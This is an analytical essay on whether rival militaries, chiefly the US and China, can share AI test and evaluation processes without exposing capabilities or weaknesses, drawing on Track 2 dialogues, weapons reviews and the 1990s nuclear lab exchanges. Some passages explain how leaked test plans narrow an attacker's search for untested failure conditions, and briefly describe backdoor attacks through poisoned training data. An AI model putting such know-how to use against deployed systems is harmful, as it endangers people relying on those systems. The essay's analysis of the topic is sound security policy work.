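# Whether sharing military AI test processes can avoid revealing capabilities and vulnerabilities

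## What militaries test, and what sharing the process would mean

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) means checking that a system meets its specification and is fit for its intended use. Many military sources call much the same thing "test and evaluation" (T&E). Armed forces have long done this for aircraft, ships and missiles, and those adopting artificial intelligence (AI) have had to adapt the practice to software that learns from examples. Some security experts propose that rival militaries, especially those of the United States and China, should tell each other how they test AI systems without disclosing the results or how the systems work.

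Such an exchange would be a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that states take to lower the risk of war by accident or misjudgment. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A government that considers sharing test information has two worries. One is capability disclosure, in which a rival learns, against the government's wishes, what the government's systems can do. The think tank IAPS uses a similar term for the unintended spread of information about how advanced a country's or developer's offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) AI is. The other is that a rival learns of a vulnerability, a condition or input under which a system fails and which an adversary could bring about. The proposal depends on how much of a test process a government can describe without revealing capabilities or vulnerabilities.

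### Why AI systems need testing throughout their lives

Someone testing a conventional program can read the rules its programmers wrote and work out which cases to try. In machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples, correct its wrong outputs, and let it develop its own procedure. That procedure is stored in the model's parameters, which may number in the hundreds of millions for a vision model and generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that small changes in input can alter what a model does, and that its outputs depend in complex ways on its training data. A good score under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform under another. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing of the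 traditional kind is no longer feasible for many AI components.

Developers also update these systems often, and some systems keep learning after deployment, so the version in use may differ from the version that passed testing. The department therefore wants test teams involved from the start of development, and wants validation to continue in the field.

A military has its own reasons to test its AI, but it also has reason to care whether its rival does the same, because a malfunction can look like an attack. In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) describe an Indian BrahMos missile that came down in the Mian Channu area of Pakistan in March 2022. India called it an accident and nobody died, but the incident raised fears that Pakistan would respond in kind. Wallin and Reddie do not blame AI for that launch, but they expect such close calls to become more common as militaries put poorly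 tested AI into targeting and early warning.

US and Chinese experts have played out such a case in a Track 2 (unofficial) dialogue. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior US official described a tabletop exercise in which one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot because of an algorithm's error. The participants soon saw that neither side would believe that explanation. The official argued that a government could not show the killing was an accident without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and openness.

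Competition makes the danger worse. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a "race to the bottom" on safety. A military that suspects its rival of cutting tests short feels pressure to cut its own, and each side ends up fielding unsafe systems because it fears the other will field them first. Credible information about a rival's testing could reduce that fear, though Horowitz and Scharre also note that a state can publicly praise testing while neglecting it in private.

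### The levels of test information

Sharing "how we test" can mean sharing anything from definitions of terms to test data. Suppose a military has a drone whose software recognises enemy vehicles through a camera, and its testers want to know how the software copes with fog. The table lists what they might share, from the most general information to the most detailed.

| Level | What it contains | The fog example |
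| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminology | What the words mean | "Poor visibility" means that fog, rain, smoke or dust shortens the distance at which a camera can make out a vehicle |
| Policy | Who must test, and when | Test in poor visibility before deployment and after every major update |
| Standards and criteria | How thorough testing must be, and how testers rank errors | Run more poor-visibility trials where a wrong identification could kill |
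| General methods | Techniques that suit many systems | Film vehicles in real fog, add simulated fog to clear footage, and compare the two |
| Test plan for one system | The conditions, equipment and pass marks for a particular system | Test down to 500 metres' visibility, the limit in this drone's specification, with a few runs in thicker fog |
| Test results | What the test found | The software misses 30% of targets below 500 metres |
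| System data | The model, its training and test data, software and design documents | The trained model and the fog images it learned from |

Process-level information covers terminology, policy, standards and criteria, and general methods. It describes how a military organises and conducts testing in general, without naming any system. A rival would learn almost nothing from the instruction "test in poor visibility", since any competent camera tester would do this anyway. Test results and system data are clearly not part of the process. A rival who learned that the software misses 30% of targets when visibility is below 500 metres would know to move vehicles in fog or lay smoke.

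General methods are the most technical part of the process, and the United States already publishes a good deal about them. The U.S. Department of Defense cleared its guidebook for unlimited public release, including chapters on preparing training data, simulation, and mathematical proof as a supplement to physical trials. A method can also cover how hard testers try to draw out a model's strongest performance in order to measure it, which evaluators of AI models call elicitation.

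Wallin and Reddie offer a technical reason to think that militaries can share test methods without revealing capabilities. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI, are similar enough that a technique for testing one used in medical diagnosis can also work on one used in intelligence analysis. A researcher can therefore publish a new way of evaluating a network without disclosing the training and engineering that make it perform well. AI companies do something similar when they publish safety research but guard their model designs and training data.

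The disputed level is the test plan, which describes process and reports no outcome but may still reveal something about the drone. The 500-metre visibility limit may reflect the worst weather in which commanders expect to fly it, or the point at which the engineers begin to doubt the camera, and a foreign analyst would try to work out which. Wallin and Reddie's argument is weaker here. They distinguish high-level specifications, such as compliance with international law, from low-level ones, which may be closely tied to performance goals. A visibility limit for a particular drone is a very low-level specification. Removing the drone's name would help only if a reader could not guess the drone from the conditions.

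### The Horowitz–Scharre proposal

The original proposal takes up only a few paragraphs in a longer list of possible measures. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries, alone or together, publish details of the test and evaluation processes they use for military AI "without revealing details about specific technical capabilities". Related measures on the list include public statements by leaders on the importance of testing, international testing standards, and joint civilian research on AI safety. Horowitz and Scharre present the whole list as preliminary ideas for study and do not advocate any of them.

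They mean publication open to everyone, which a state can do without waiting for a partner. They think Washington might accept this more readily than an intrusive measure, because the United States already promotes similar norms, and that other countries might join to learn from the American military. Since better testing could also make a rival's weapons more effective, they add that a cautious state could release only high-level information about its bureaucratic procedures. That would leave out much of what the general-methods row covers.

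Their model is the legal weapons review, in which lawyers check whether the law of war permits a new weapon before the armed forces use it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to make this check, and the United States does so under Defense Department policy. Horowitz and Scharre point out that the American military promotes strict reviews as a norm but does not share its reviews of specific weapons.

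The United States has made a substantial part of its review process public. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) answered a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) by listing the directives that require reviews, with links to the texts, and the office responsible in each service. It published the answers "in the interests of transparency". In 2020, the US delegation told a United Nations meeting that it had proposed a number of good practices for such reviews (*Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2020).

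Other states similarly describe their review procedures but restrict access to the reviews themselves. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) gathers descriptions of the procedure from nine countries. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts them to people who need to know. The Netherlands does the same, citing the operational details and manufacturers' trade secrets in its reviews. The Dutch did disclose that their reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. A government can therefore disclose aggregate results without naming any weapon.

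The arrangement has critics. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the rule, observed that states asking for more openness about reviews had focused on procedures and tended to leave out outcomes. The International Committee of the Red Cross had encouraged states to share how reviews of existing systems with autonomous functions had ensured compliance with the law, which is the information that would help them agree on what to forbid. By 2023 the UN expert group had agreed, in a report quoted in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, that exchanging "relevant best practices" could improve reviews of autonomous weapons.

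Weapons reviews are a precedent for publishing a procedure for years while keeping the individual files closed. They are a weaker precedent for sharing technical test methods. Weapons lawyers apply public treaties, so a description of their procedure tells a rival little new. Test engineers choose their own techniques and thresholds, so a description of those would reveal more about the system itself.

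### The 22 model practices

A more detailed version of the idea came out of nearly two years of Track 2 talks. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper recommending 22 practices for testing military AI. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), earlier meetings had brought together academics and former officials, some from Russia, with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law. The aim was to find out whether the delegations could agree on anything about testing weapons that rely heavily on AI.

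DefenseScoop's account of the Thailand meeting in May 2024 apparently describes a late stage of the same effort. The American participants had met Pentagon officials beforehand and hoped to finalise proposed testing standards at the meeting. Discussing criteria could be uncomfortable even when no real system was involved. At a session on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75% and said the result would be "one dead American", the former US official told DefenseScoop. The Chinese official may have been joking.

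Most of the practices concern what a military should do at home. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, recommends testing a system before deployment and then until it is retired, including before each move to a different operating environment. It recommends that tests resemble real operations as closely as possible and that "red teams", groups that play the attacker, look for unforeseen errors. It also recommends that test plans identify the catastrophic errors that could occur in operation and how to prevent them. A plan that follows this advice lists ways the system could fail, which is another reason to treat plans differently from policies.

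The experts say that governments should talk to learn from each other and share lessons from developing and deploying military AI, including lessons about testing standards and how testing reduces incidents. "Lessons learned" could cover both process and results. "We now test in fog more often" is a lesson about process, but the reason for the change may be a test result. The experts also want governments to consider common standards for investigating serious accidents with military AI, with protection for classified information. The former US official thought this proposal especially practical, since neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into its own military.

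On public release the wording is firm about the principle and soft about the particulars. States "should publicly release aspects of their processes and approaches". Where national security allows, they should then *consider* releasing:

- documentation standards, and policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled military systems
- the criteria that decide how rigorously to test safety-critical components, and how to reduce their risks
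- the criteria for judging how severe a potential accident would be
- legal review standards, and procedures for weighing AI risk within the overall risk of a system

All of this is on the process side of the table, and the experts do not ask for test plans or results. Their agreement is not binding, and they leave governments to consider which practices might one day form part of a political or legal instrument.

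### Sharing terminology alone

The most modest exchange has already taken place. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a separate Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings (2025) reports that participants found early on that they could not understand each other's positions precisely because they lacked shared definitions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and joined the Thailand talks, described the same problem to DefenseScoop. Where Americans said "system", he explained, the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

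The Brookings and Tsinghua teams responded with glossaries, and progress was slow. By February 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. They chose to publish separate glossaries so that each team could see what the other meant without having to agree. Brookings (2024) released the American glossary in August of that year and has since added ten terms. Nine of these came after a meeting in Munich. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk at that meeting and each defined nine.

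The American and Chinese definitions differ enough to matter for testing. The American experts use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts follow their government in dividing such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, runs without human control for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and keeps learning beyond what humans can predict. A weapon can meet the American definition with only one or two of those features. If each government promised to test its "autonomous weapons" strictly but applied the term only to weapons it found troubling, the two promises could cover quite different weapons.

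Sharing terminology reveals very little. Both teams drew heavily on public sources, such as military dictionaries, national standards and papers submitted to the UN, and neither glossary is official. The dialogue was still running in July 2026, when R. David Edelman, one of its American participants, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that governments can disown its results. Official talks may cover some of the same topics. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) notes that the two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

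The vocabulary for testing remains limited. The American glossary has no separate entry for test and evaluation. Its entry on the AI life cycle includes "test the AI system" as one of five steps, followed by deployment and a loop of further training. The Chinese entry adopts an international standard with a phase for verification and validation and a later one for re-evaluation.

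## How a description of testing can reveal capabilities

Sharing test procedures can reveal more than sharing definitions, because a military seldom pays to test for something it has no reason to expect. A foreign analyst who learns of a procedure can try to infer the reason for it.

In *Topics for track IIs*, written for IAPS, Guest and Williams (2024) discuss what American and Chinese experts can safely talk about in unofficial meetings. They focus on advanced AI in general, such as the large models that companies build, rather than weapons in particular. They consider discussion of good safety practice low-risk overall, but they describe several ways it could disclose capabilities. Some of these apply to weapons better than others.

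### Working backwards from a method

If an expert mentions that an AI company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the models could have it. Companies run such tests because a general-purpose model can pick up skills that nobody planned. Militaries, by contrast, usually order a capability first and bring in testers while engineers are still building it. A new test for drone swarms therefore suggests that a swarm programme exists, but it is weaker evidence that the swarms work. It may not even show that a programme exists, because a military that expects to face enemy swarms also needs some to practise against.

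A sudden rise in precautions can suggest a jump in capability. Guest and Williams point to Anthropic, an AI company whose 2023 policy tied stricter security to more capable models. Some of these measures, such as limits on how employees use a model, are hard for outsiders to see. But anyone who learned that the company had adopted them could look up what level of capability requires them.

Military rules can let a rival infer a weapon's capabilities from the precautions taken with it. Writing for Tsinghua CISS, Qi Haotian of Peking University notes that the Pentagon requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. This public rule doesn't reveal anything about a particular weapon, but news that a particular drone had gone to senior review would suggest that it was highly autonomous. The inference is much weaker when no rule links precautions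 to capability, because a military might tighten its testing after an accident, a critical audit or the appointment of a new minister.

Some evaluation methods suit only certain AI architectures, so describing the method may disclose the design. This may matter less for a weapon's software if Wallin and Reddie are right that one technique can test many kinds of neural network. But a description can still reveal other parts of the weapon. If it mentions a fog test that compares a drone's camera footage with its radar returns, readers learn that the drone carries radar.

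Other lessons about testing make sense only to people who have a system at a certain level, so sharing one suggests that the sharer has such a system. This reasoning applies to weapons with little change. Suppose an engineer advises foreign colleagues to fly more than 200 drones together because smaller trials miss a fault in how the drones keep formation. Even though the engineer has named no system and given no performance figures, the colleagues can infer that the engineer's country has probably flown more than 200 drones at once.

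Guest and Williams add that the choice of subject can be informative. If one delegation talks mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the first has seen its own models improve at hacking. A military delegation that kept returning to swarms would prompt a similar guess about its progress with swarms.

### How much a rival learns

An example with invented numbers shows why these inferences differ in strength. A rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has drone swarms, and the country then publishes a test that only swarms need. The rival estimates that a country with swarms would publish such a test 80% of the time, and that a country without them would do so 10% of the time, perhaps because it was planning ahead.

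In a hypothetical group of 100 countries in this position, 20 have swarms. Sixteen of those 20 publish the test, as do eight of the 80 without swarms. Since 16 of the 24 countries that publish have swarms, publication raises the rival's estimate that a country has them from 20% to 67%.

Suppose instead that the test is generic, such as a check that drones keep their radio link. Again, 80% of countries with swarms publish it, but so do 60% of countries without them. Of the countries that publish it, 16 have swarms and 48 don't, so the estimate rises only to 25%.

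| What the country publishes | Chance if it has swarms | Chance if it does not | Rival's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test that only swarms need | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| A generic drone test | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Its test procedures, with no swarm test among them | 20% | 90% | 5% |

In general, the rival gets the new odds by multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the two chances. The odds of swarms start at 1 to 4. The swarm test has a ratio of 8, which makes the odds 2 to 1. The generic test has a ratio of 4/3, which makes them 1 to 3. The last row of the table shows that an omission can also be informative. If a country publishes what looks like a full set of procedures and swarms are missing, the rival has some reason to think swarms are less likely.

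How much a test procedure reveals therefore depends mainly on how specific it is to countries that have the capability, and much less on how technical it is. A page of mathematics that every laboratory already uses has a ratio close to 1 and reveals almost nothing, while the engineer's plain remark about 200 drones could reveal a great deal. This is a reason not to rely entirely on the levels of test information. A general method is usually safe to share, but only because countries without the capability would use it too.

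How much the swarm test reveals also depends on what the rival already believes. If satellite photographs have already made the rival 90% sure that the country has swarms, the test raises the estimate only to 99%. Governments can also change how much a published test reveals. If countries without swarms routinely wrote swarm tests in advance, publishing one would be much weaker evidence that a country has them.

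In AI safety research, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) warn that evaluating what models can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive security information that could leak to a partner. But they think shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation.

### The counterintelligence objection

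Meeting a rival to discuss test processes carries a different risk from sharing documents, because it exposes people. A foreign intelligence service can send skilled questioners, find out who knows what, and pick someone to recruit. Guest and Williams leave this risk out of their brief and say they would welcome work on it. Publishing a test process, as Horowitz and Scharre proposed, avoids this risk because nobody has to meet.

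Publication does not remove the related worry that a rival can combine scattered facts that are harmless by themselves. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives the example of Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, who visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s. His Chinese hosts asked many questions about the American weapons programme, and Agnew recalled telling them very little. When he asked to take home some rock cores, his hosts agreed, and Los Alamos analysed the cores.

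The rock mattered because the shaking that distant instruments record from an underground explosion depends on both the size of the blast and the ground around it. An analyst who knows the ground can better estimate the size of the blast. A similar concern led the institute that had run China's nuclear tests to decline a joint study in 1996, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). American scientists had proposed studying the vibrations from mining in both countries, to help monitors tell mining from nuclear tests. The institute feared that the data would help others work out the power of its past explosions.

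Weak clues can add up quickly. In the swarm example, eight separate facts, each as uninformative as the generic drone test, would together raise the rival's estimate from 20% to 71%, slightly more than the swarm test does alone. This calculation assumes that the facts are independent, but published procedures often are not. A military that releases one routine procedure may release all of them as a matter of policy, whether or not it has swarms.

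### The laboratory exchanges of 1994–1999

The United States and China have tried something close to process-level sharing in a field more sensitive than AI testing. In July 1994 the State Department asked for scientific contacts between the three American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. According to Prindle, who managed the China work at one of the American laboratories, one aim the two sides agreed on was to build trust by sharing information about how each country ran its nuclear facilities, while protecting national security.

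The scientists worked mainly on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, ways to verify arms control treaties, and export controls. Their largest project was a mid-1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to protect a storage vault. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software, and the Chinese supplied the room, the nuclear material and the equipment for measuring it. Weapon design was not on the agenda. A group of officials from six American government bodies, including the State and Defense Departments, oversaw the programme. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos until 1997, found the supervision stifling.

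The exchanges ended because of a spying scandal. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead. A House committee under Christopher Cox investigated the matter in 1998. Its report accused China of stealing warhead designs and cast suspicion on the laboratories. American agencies and Congress then discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the laboratories.

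In 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded, according to Hecker, that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had probably speeded up its programme as a result. But nobody has publicly traced the loss of that information to the exchanges. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker writes that in nearly thirty years nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

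The W88 information cannot have come from the joint projects, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the first workshops took place in 1996. The dates don't rule out the less formal visits between Chinese and American weapons scientists as a source, since those had been going on since the late 1970s.

Almost all of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Hecker and Prindle helped to build the exchanges. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which took part, published the reply to Cox, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), in which it insists on "elaborate controls" from the beginning. Successful spies also leave few traces, so the record supports only the claim that five years of closely supervised exchange produced no publicly known leak.

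Hecker also thinks China wanted to learn how the Americans did things more than what they had built, which counts against the view that sharing processes is harmless. Knowledge of how to run a good laboratory stays useful for longer than information about a particular weapon. Chinese scientists who had trained in the West took home an understanding of how American institutions work, including the importance of checking computer codes against experiments. Hecker still believes the exchanges were right, partly because they led to better protection of Chinese nuclear material. A sceptic could accept all of Hecker's facts and conclude that the United States had helped a rival become more capable.

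The scandal did lasting political damage. When the two sides discussed restarting the programme in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the programme never resumed in its old form. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging a restart with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hecker finds the same accusations in a recent congressional report on the Energy Department's research ties with China. Suspicion can evidently end an exchange whether or not it has leaked anything.

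### What a country gains from disclosure

Intelligence flows in both directions. In 1994 Hecker and four colleagues toured Chinese weapons laboratories and gained insight "far beyond anything the U.S. had ever been given". Prindle reports that the US embassy in Beijing valued a 1997 workshop on export controls as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. But access was limited, and Hecker did not know that the organisation hosting him carried out a nuclear test during the week of the 1994 tour.

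Former US officials have made the same case for talking to China about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a July 2026 event at which Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché in Beijing, described dialogue as a form of self-preservation. Chu argued that talks let Washington see where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding and failing, and that without them the United States would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it also gives officials in Beijing, who can read it too, a good reason to say as little as possible.

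Disclosure can also help the country that makes it. Guest and Williams note that states have sometimes calmed a rivalry by deliberately revealing what they had, for instance by easing fears of surprise attack. A strength can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Secrecy can help too, because a rival unsure of what a country has may act more cautiously, and one who knows the country's strengths can prepare for them or compete elsewhere.

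The effect of disclosure depends heavily on what the rival believed beforehand. Guest and Williams suspect, though not confidently, that security agencies tend to assume the worst, in which case accurate information would often reassure them and slow an arms race. They cite two formal models of technology races. In one, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of getting the technology first.

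A weaker country may see this differently, since an accurate picture of its forces could show a stronger rival where to strike. Chinese experts come close to this argument but don't apply it to AI testing. In the Tsinghua CISS collection, Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, leaving the weaker side to fear that it must use its weapons or lose them. Yet Qi suggests that the two countries might one day try "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices" to reduce misjudgment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who is more cautious, thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve in the near term, and would rather build on existing agreements of principle than rush into technical cooperation between the militaries.

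China's official complaint about unequal demands concerns nuclear weapons. Beijing has refused to join arms control talks with Washington and Moscow because its arsenal is far smaller, and Hecker quotes its position that "one should not ask the restrained to do more". The mining study shows how the same imbalance can affect an exchange of technical data. China has carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so if outsiders could work out the power of an explosion, it would have exposed a much larger share of China's experience than of America's.

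## How test knowledge could help an adversary

A rival that knows what a weapon can do still has to find a way to beat it, and information about testing can shorten the search. The rival's engineers can also use that information to make their own weapons more reliable. These harms need separate treatment because a test method that is useless for attacking a particular drone may still be very useful for building a better one.

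### Searching for what the tests missed

Anyone who wants to defeat a system must find a condition in which it fails. An attacker who knows nothing about the system has to guess, which is risky. A drone may destroy the vehicle that was supposed to fool it, or the drone's owner may notice the attempt and fix the weakness. An attacker who sees the test results can look up a condition in which the system failed. A test plan reveals less, but it lists the conditions that testers covered and so indicates which ones they never tried.

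Suppose ten kinds of weather, ten viewing angles and ten camouflage patterns make 1,000 combinations, and ten of these, scattered at random, cause a drone's software to misidentify a vehicle. Testers try 900 combinations, find nine of the ten faults and fix them. An attacker who picks a combination at random now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a fault, down from 1 in 100 before the tests. But if the attacker gets the list of 900 tested combinations, only 100 remain to search, and the chance returns to 1 in 100.

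The testing was still worthwhile because it removed nine faults. But the attacker needs only one fault, and the list makes a remaining one much easier to find. A description of the general method, such as "vary the weather, angle and camouflage, and fix whatever fails", would leave the attacker with all 1,000 combinations to search.

This example simplifies real conditions. Software that copes with both light and thick fog probably copes with the fog in between, so an attacker could guess some of the list without seeing it. The list is also most useful to an attacker who cannot easily experiment. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could try all 1,000 combinations on a computer and would gain little from knowing which ones the testers had covered.

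The pass mark in a test plan shows how much failure a military will tolerate. If a drone's software must identify 90% of vehicles in rain to pass, a drone that only just passed will miss one in ten. A lower pass mark for rain than for sunshine suggests that the engineers find rain difficult. But a pass mark is only a minimum, so a rival who relied on it could face a drone that performs far better.

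Test data can reveal more than the test plan does. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the U.S. Air Force warned that an adversary who sees the training and test data, even without altering them, gains "an important tool" for finding ways to make the system fail in the field, even if it worked properly in every test. The committee wanted developers to isolate test data and testing tools as well as the model itself.

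### The case against relying on secrecy

An engineer might reply that a system is not secure if its security depends on nobody knowing how it was tested. Cryptographers have a similar rule, stated by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Openness also lets outsiders find faults that the owners can fix. On this view, a government afraid to publish its test methods should improve its tests.

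This is a good argument for publishing general methods, but it is weaker where the owners cannot fix the faults. Users of a cipher can change the key after a leak, but the National Academies committee gave several reasons why developers cannot completely repair a neural network. In a "backdoor" attack, an adversary tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a chosen trigger, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. Defences against known attacks do not work against new ones. Making a model harder to fool also often makes it less accurate, so a military may knowingly field a system with a weakness. Keeping that weakness secret can then protect the system for a while.

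It is less clear how much protection secrecy gives. The committee thought attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary security. Such attacks would presumably be harder still for a rival who had only a description of the tests. But the committee also noted that an attack developed on an easily available model sometimes works on a protected one, and that camouflage and deception require no access to the software. A rival can also learn a good deal by watching a drone in use.

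Guest and Williams consider whether knowing the details of a measure against the spread of dangerous AI makes it easier to get around. Discussing norms for publishing research is fairly safe by this standard, but explaining how a company guards its models is not. The same distinction applies to military testing. Advice to monitor a system for falling performance after deployment is safe to share, but the exact drop that triggers an alarm is not, because an attacker who knew it could work out how much interference would go unnoticed.

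### What one dataset gave away

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 608 labelled images on a public website for sharing training data. The dataset was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese name for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Most of the images showed American destroyers, and most of the rest showed allied warships. The labels were boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers, whereas academic work on ship detection usually marks whole ships. The uploader's username suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) judged in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* that the uploader had probably published the dataset by accident.

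The researchers had no Chinese model to examine, so they made a stand-in by training YOLOv8, a widely used object detector that anyone could download, on 557 of the images. On the other 51, it scored 0.926 for mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects and makes fewer false detections. The test images came from the same kinds of web sources as the training images, so for a harder test the researchers created a three-dimensional scene of a destroyer at sea and took simulated pictures from all around it, as a small drone or a satellite might see it.

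| Test images | Mean average precision | Share of components found | Share of detections that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Zhousidun*'s own test set | 0.926 | – | – |
| Simulated, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Simulated, oblique angles | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Simulated, near overhead | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The detector was usually right when it marked something, but it missed most of the radars and launchers, especially from above. If the Chinese navy had been using this model, American planners would have learned the angles from which it was least likely to recognise their ships. They might have known this before the Chinese did, since the problem did not show up in the dataset's own test images.

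However, nobody has shown that the Chinese navy used the data, and Gupta and colleagues thought no military was likely to field such a weak detector. They could not tell whether the dataset came from a university researcher, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress a defence company. The pictures came from media outlets, military websites and Google Earth, so they did not show what Chinese naval sensors could see. They chose YOLOv8 as an informed guess, because they believed no state was likely to have better models than the public ones. A simulated ship may also be harder or easier to recognise than a real one.

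The scores reflect the software of 2024, and newer tools might produce different ones. The researchers expected that adding a small number of real images could turn the weak model into a powerful detector. Their study is good evidence that outsiders can rebuild something useful from leaked system data, but not that they could do so from a test procedure. Knowing only that someone tested ship detectors from several angles would have given the researchers nothing to train a model on.

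### Making a rival's weapons more reliable

In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre point out that the main drawback of sharing test processes arises only if the sharing works, because a rival that learns to test well will field more effective weapons. A government must weigh that danger against the danger of a rival fielding unsafe weapons, and they do not say which is greater. They see the same problem with international testing standards and a similar one with joint civilian research on AI safety.

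Good test methods may be among the most valuable things a rival could acquire. Gupta and colleagues argue that governments, companies and universities all draw on the same published AI models, so their systems increasingly differ because of their data, how they gather it and how they test their models. A rival that can download a good model may still have to learn from others how to test it well.

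Chinese experts have complained about their country's testing of military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, concentrating on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Some experts wrote that tests were expensive and could be dangerous, and that China lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons. Others called for shared datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment. They also wanted developers to test components before the combined system, such as a single drone before a swarm. American publications on standards and methods could help China meet some of these needs.

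These complaints do not show how well the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, tests its systems. Only 20 of the 59 papers came from authors affiliated with the PLA or its academies, and Bresnick cautions that even these authors may not know about the latest work or be free to discuss it. Some of the problems also affect every country, since none can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

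Reports from 2026 also describe difficulties, though mostly with training and experience. In April the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, described a deputy brigade commander staying late to fix poor coordination between crewed and uncrewed equipment. The Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* treats the story as evidence of real problems in how the PLA tests, buys and deploys new equipment. In May the newspaper warned that some units had limited trust in their new systems and coordinated poorly with them, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026). Bresnick and another analyst told Euronews (2026) in June that China's AI-assisted weapons had not been through a real conflict and relied on combat simulations.

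If China tests its weapons poorly, they are more likely to cause an accident that starts a war. That is a reason for the United States to help China fix this weakness, though a sceptic could conclude from the points above that it should not. Horowitz and Scharre observe that human troops can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming. Its commanders also cannot call it back if it has lost its radio link.

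Much of the disagreement is about how a war is most likely to begin. An unreliable Chinese drone would help the United States during a war, but in peacetime it would endanger American crews operating nearby. Someone who expects China to start a war deliberately therefore has reason to hope that its weapons fail, while someone who thinks an accident is the more likely cause has reason to want them to work. How much American help would add also matters, because the PLA has a strong interest in weapons that work and will try to improve its testing anyway.

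According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer in the early 1960s by giving it basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Unlike these devices, which don't make a bomb more powerful, better testing may make an AI weapon more effective as well as safer.

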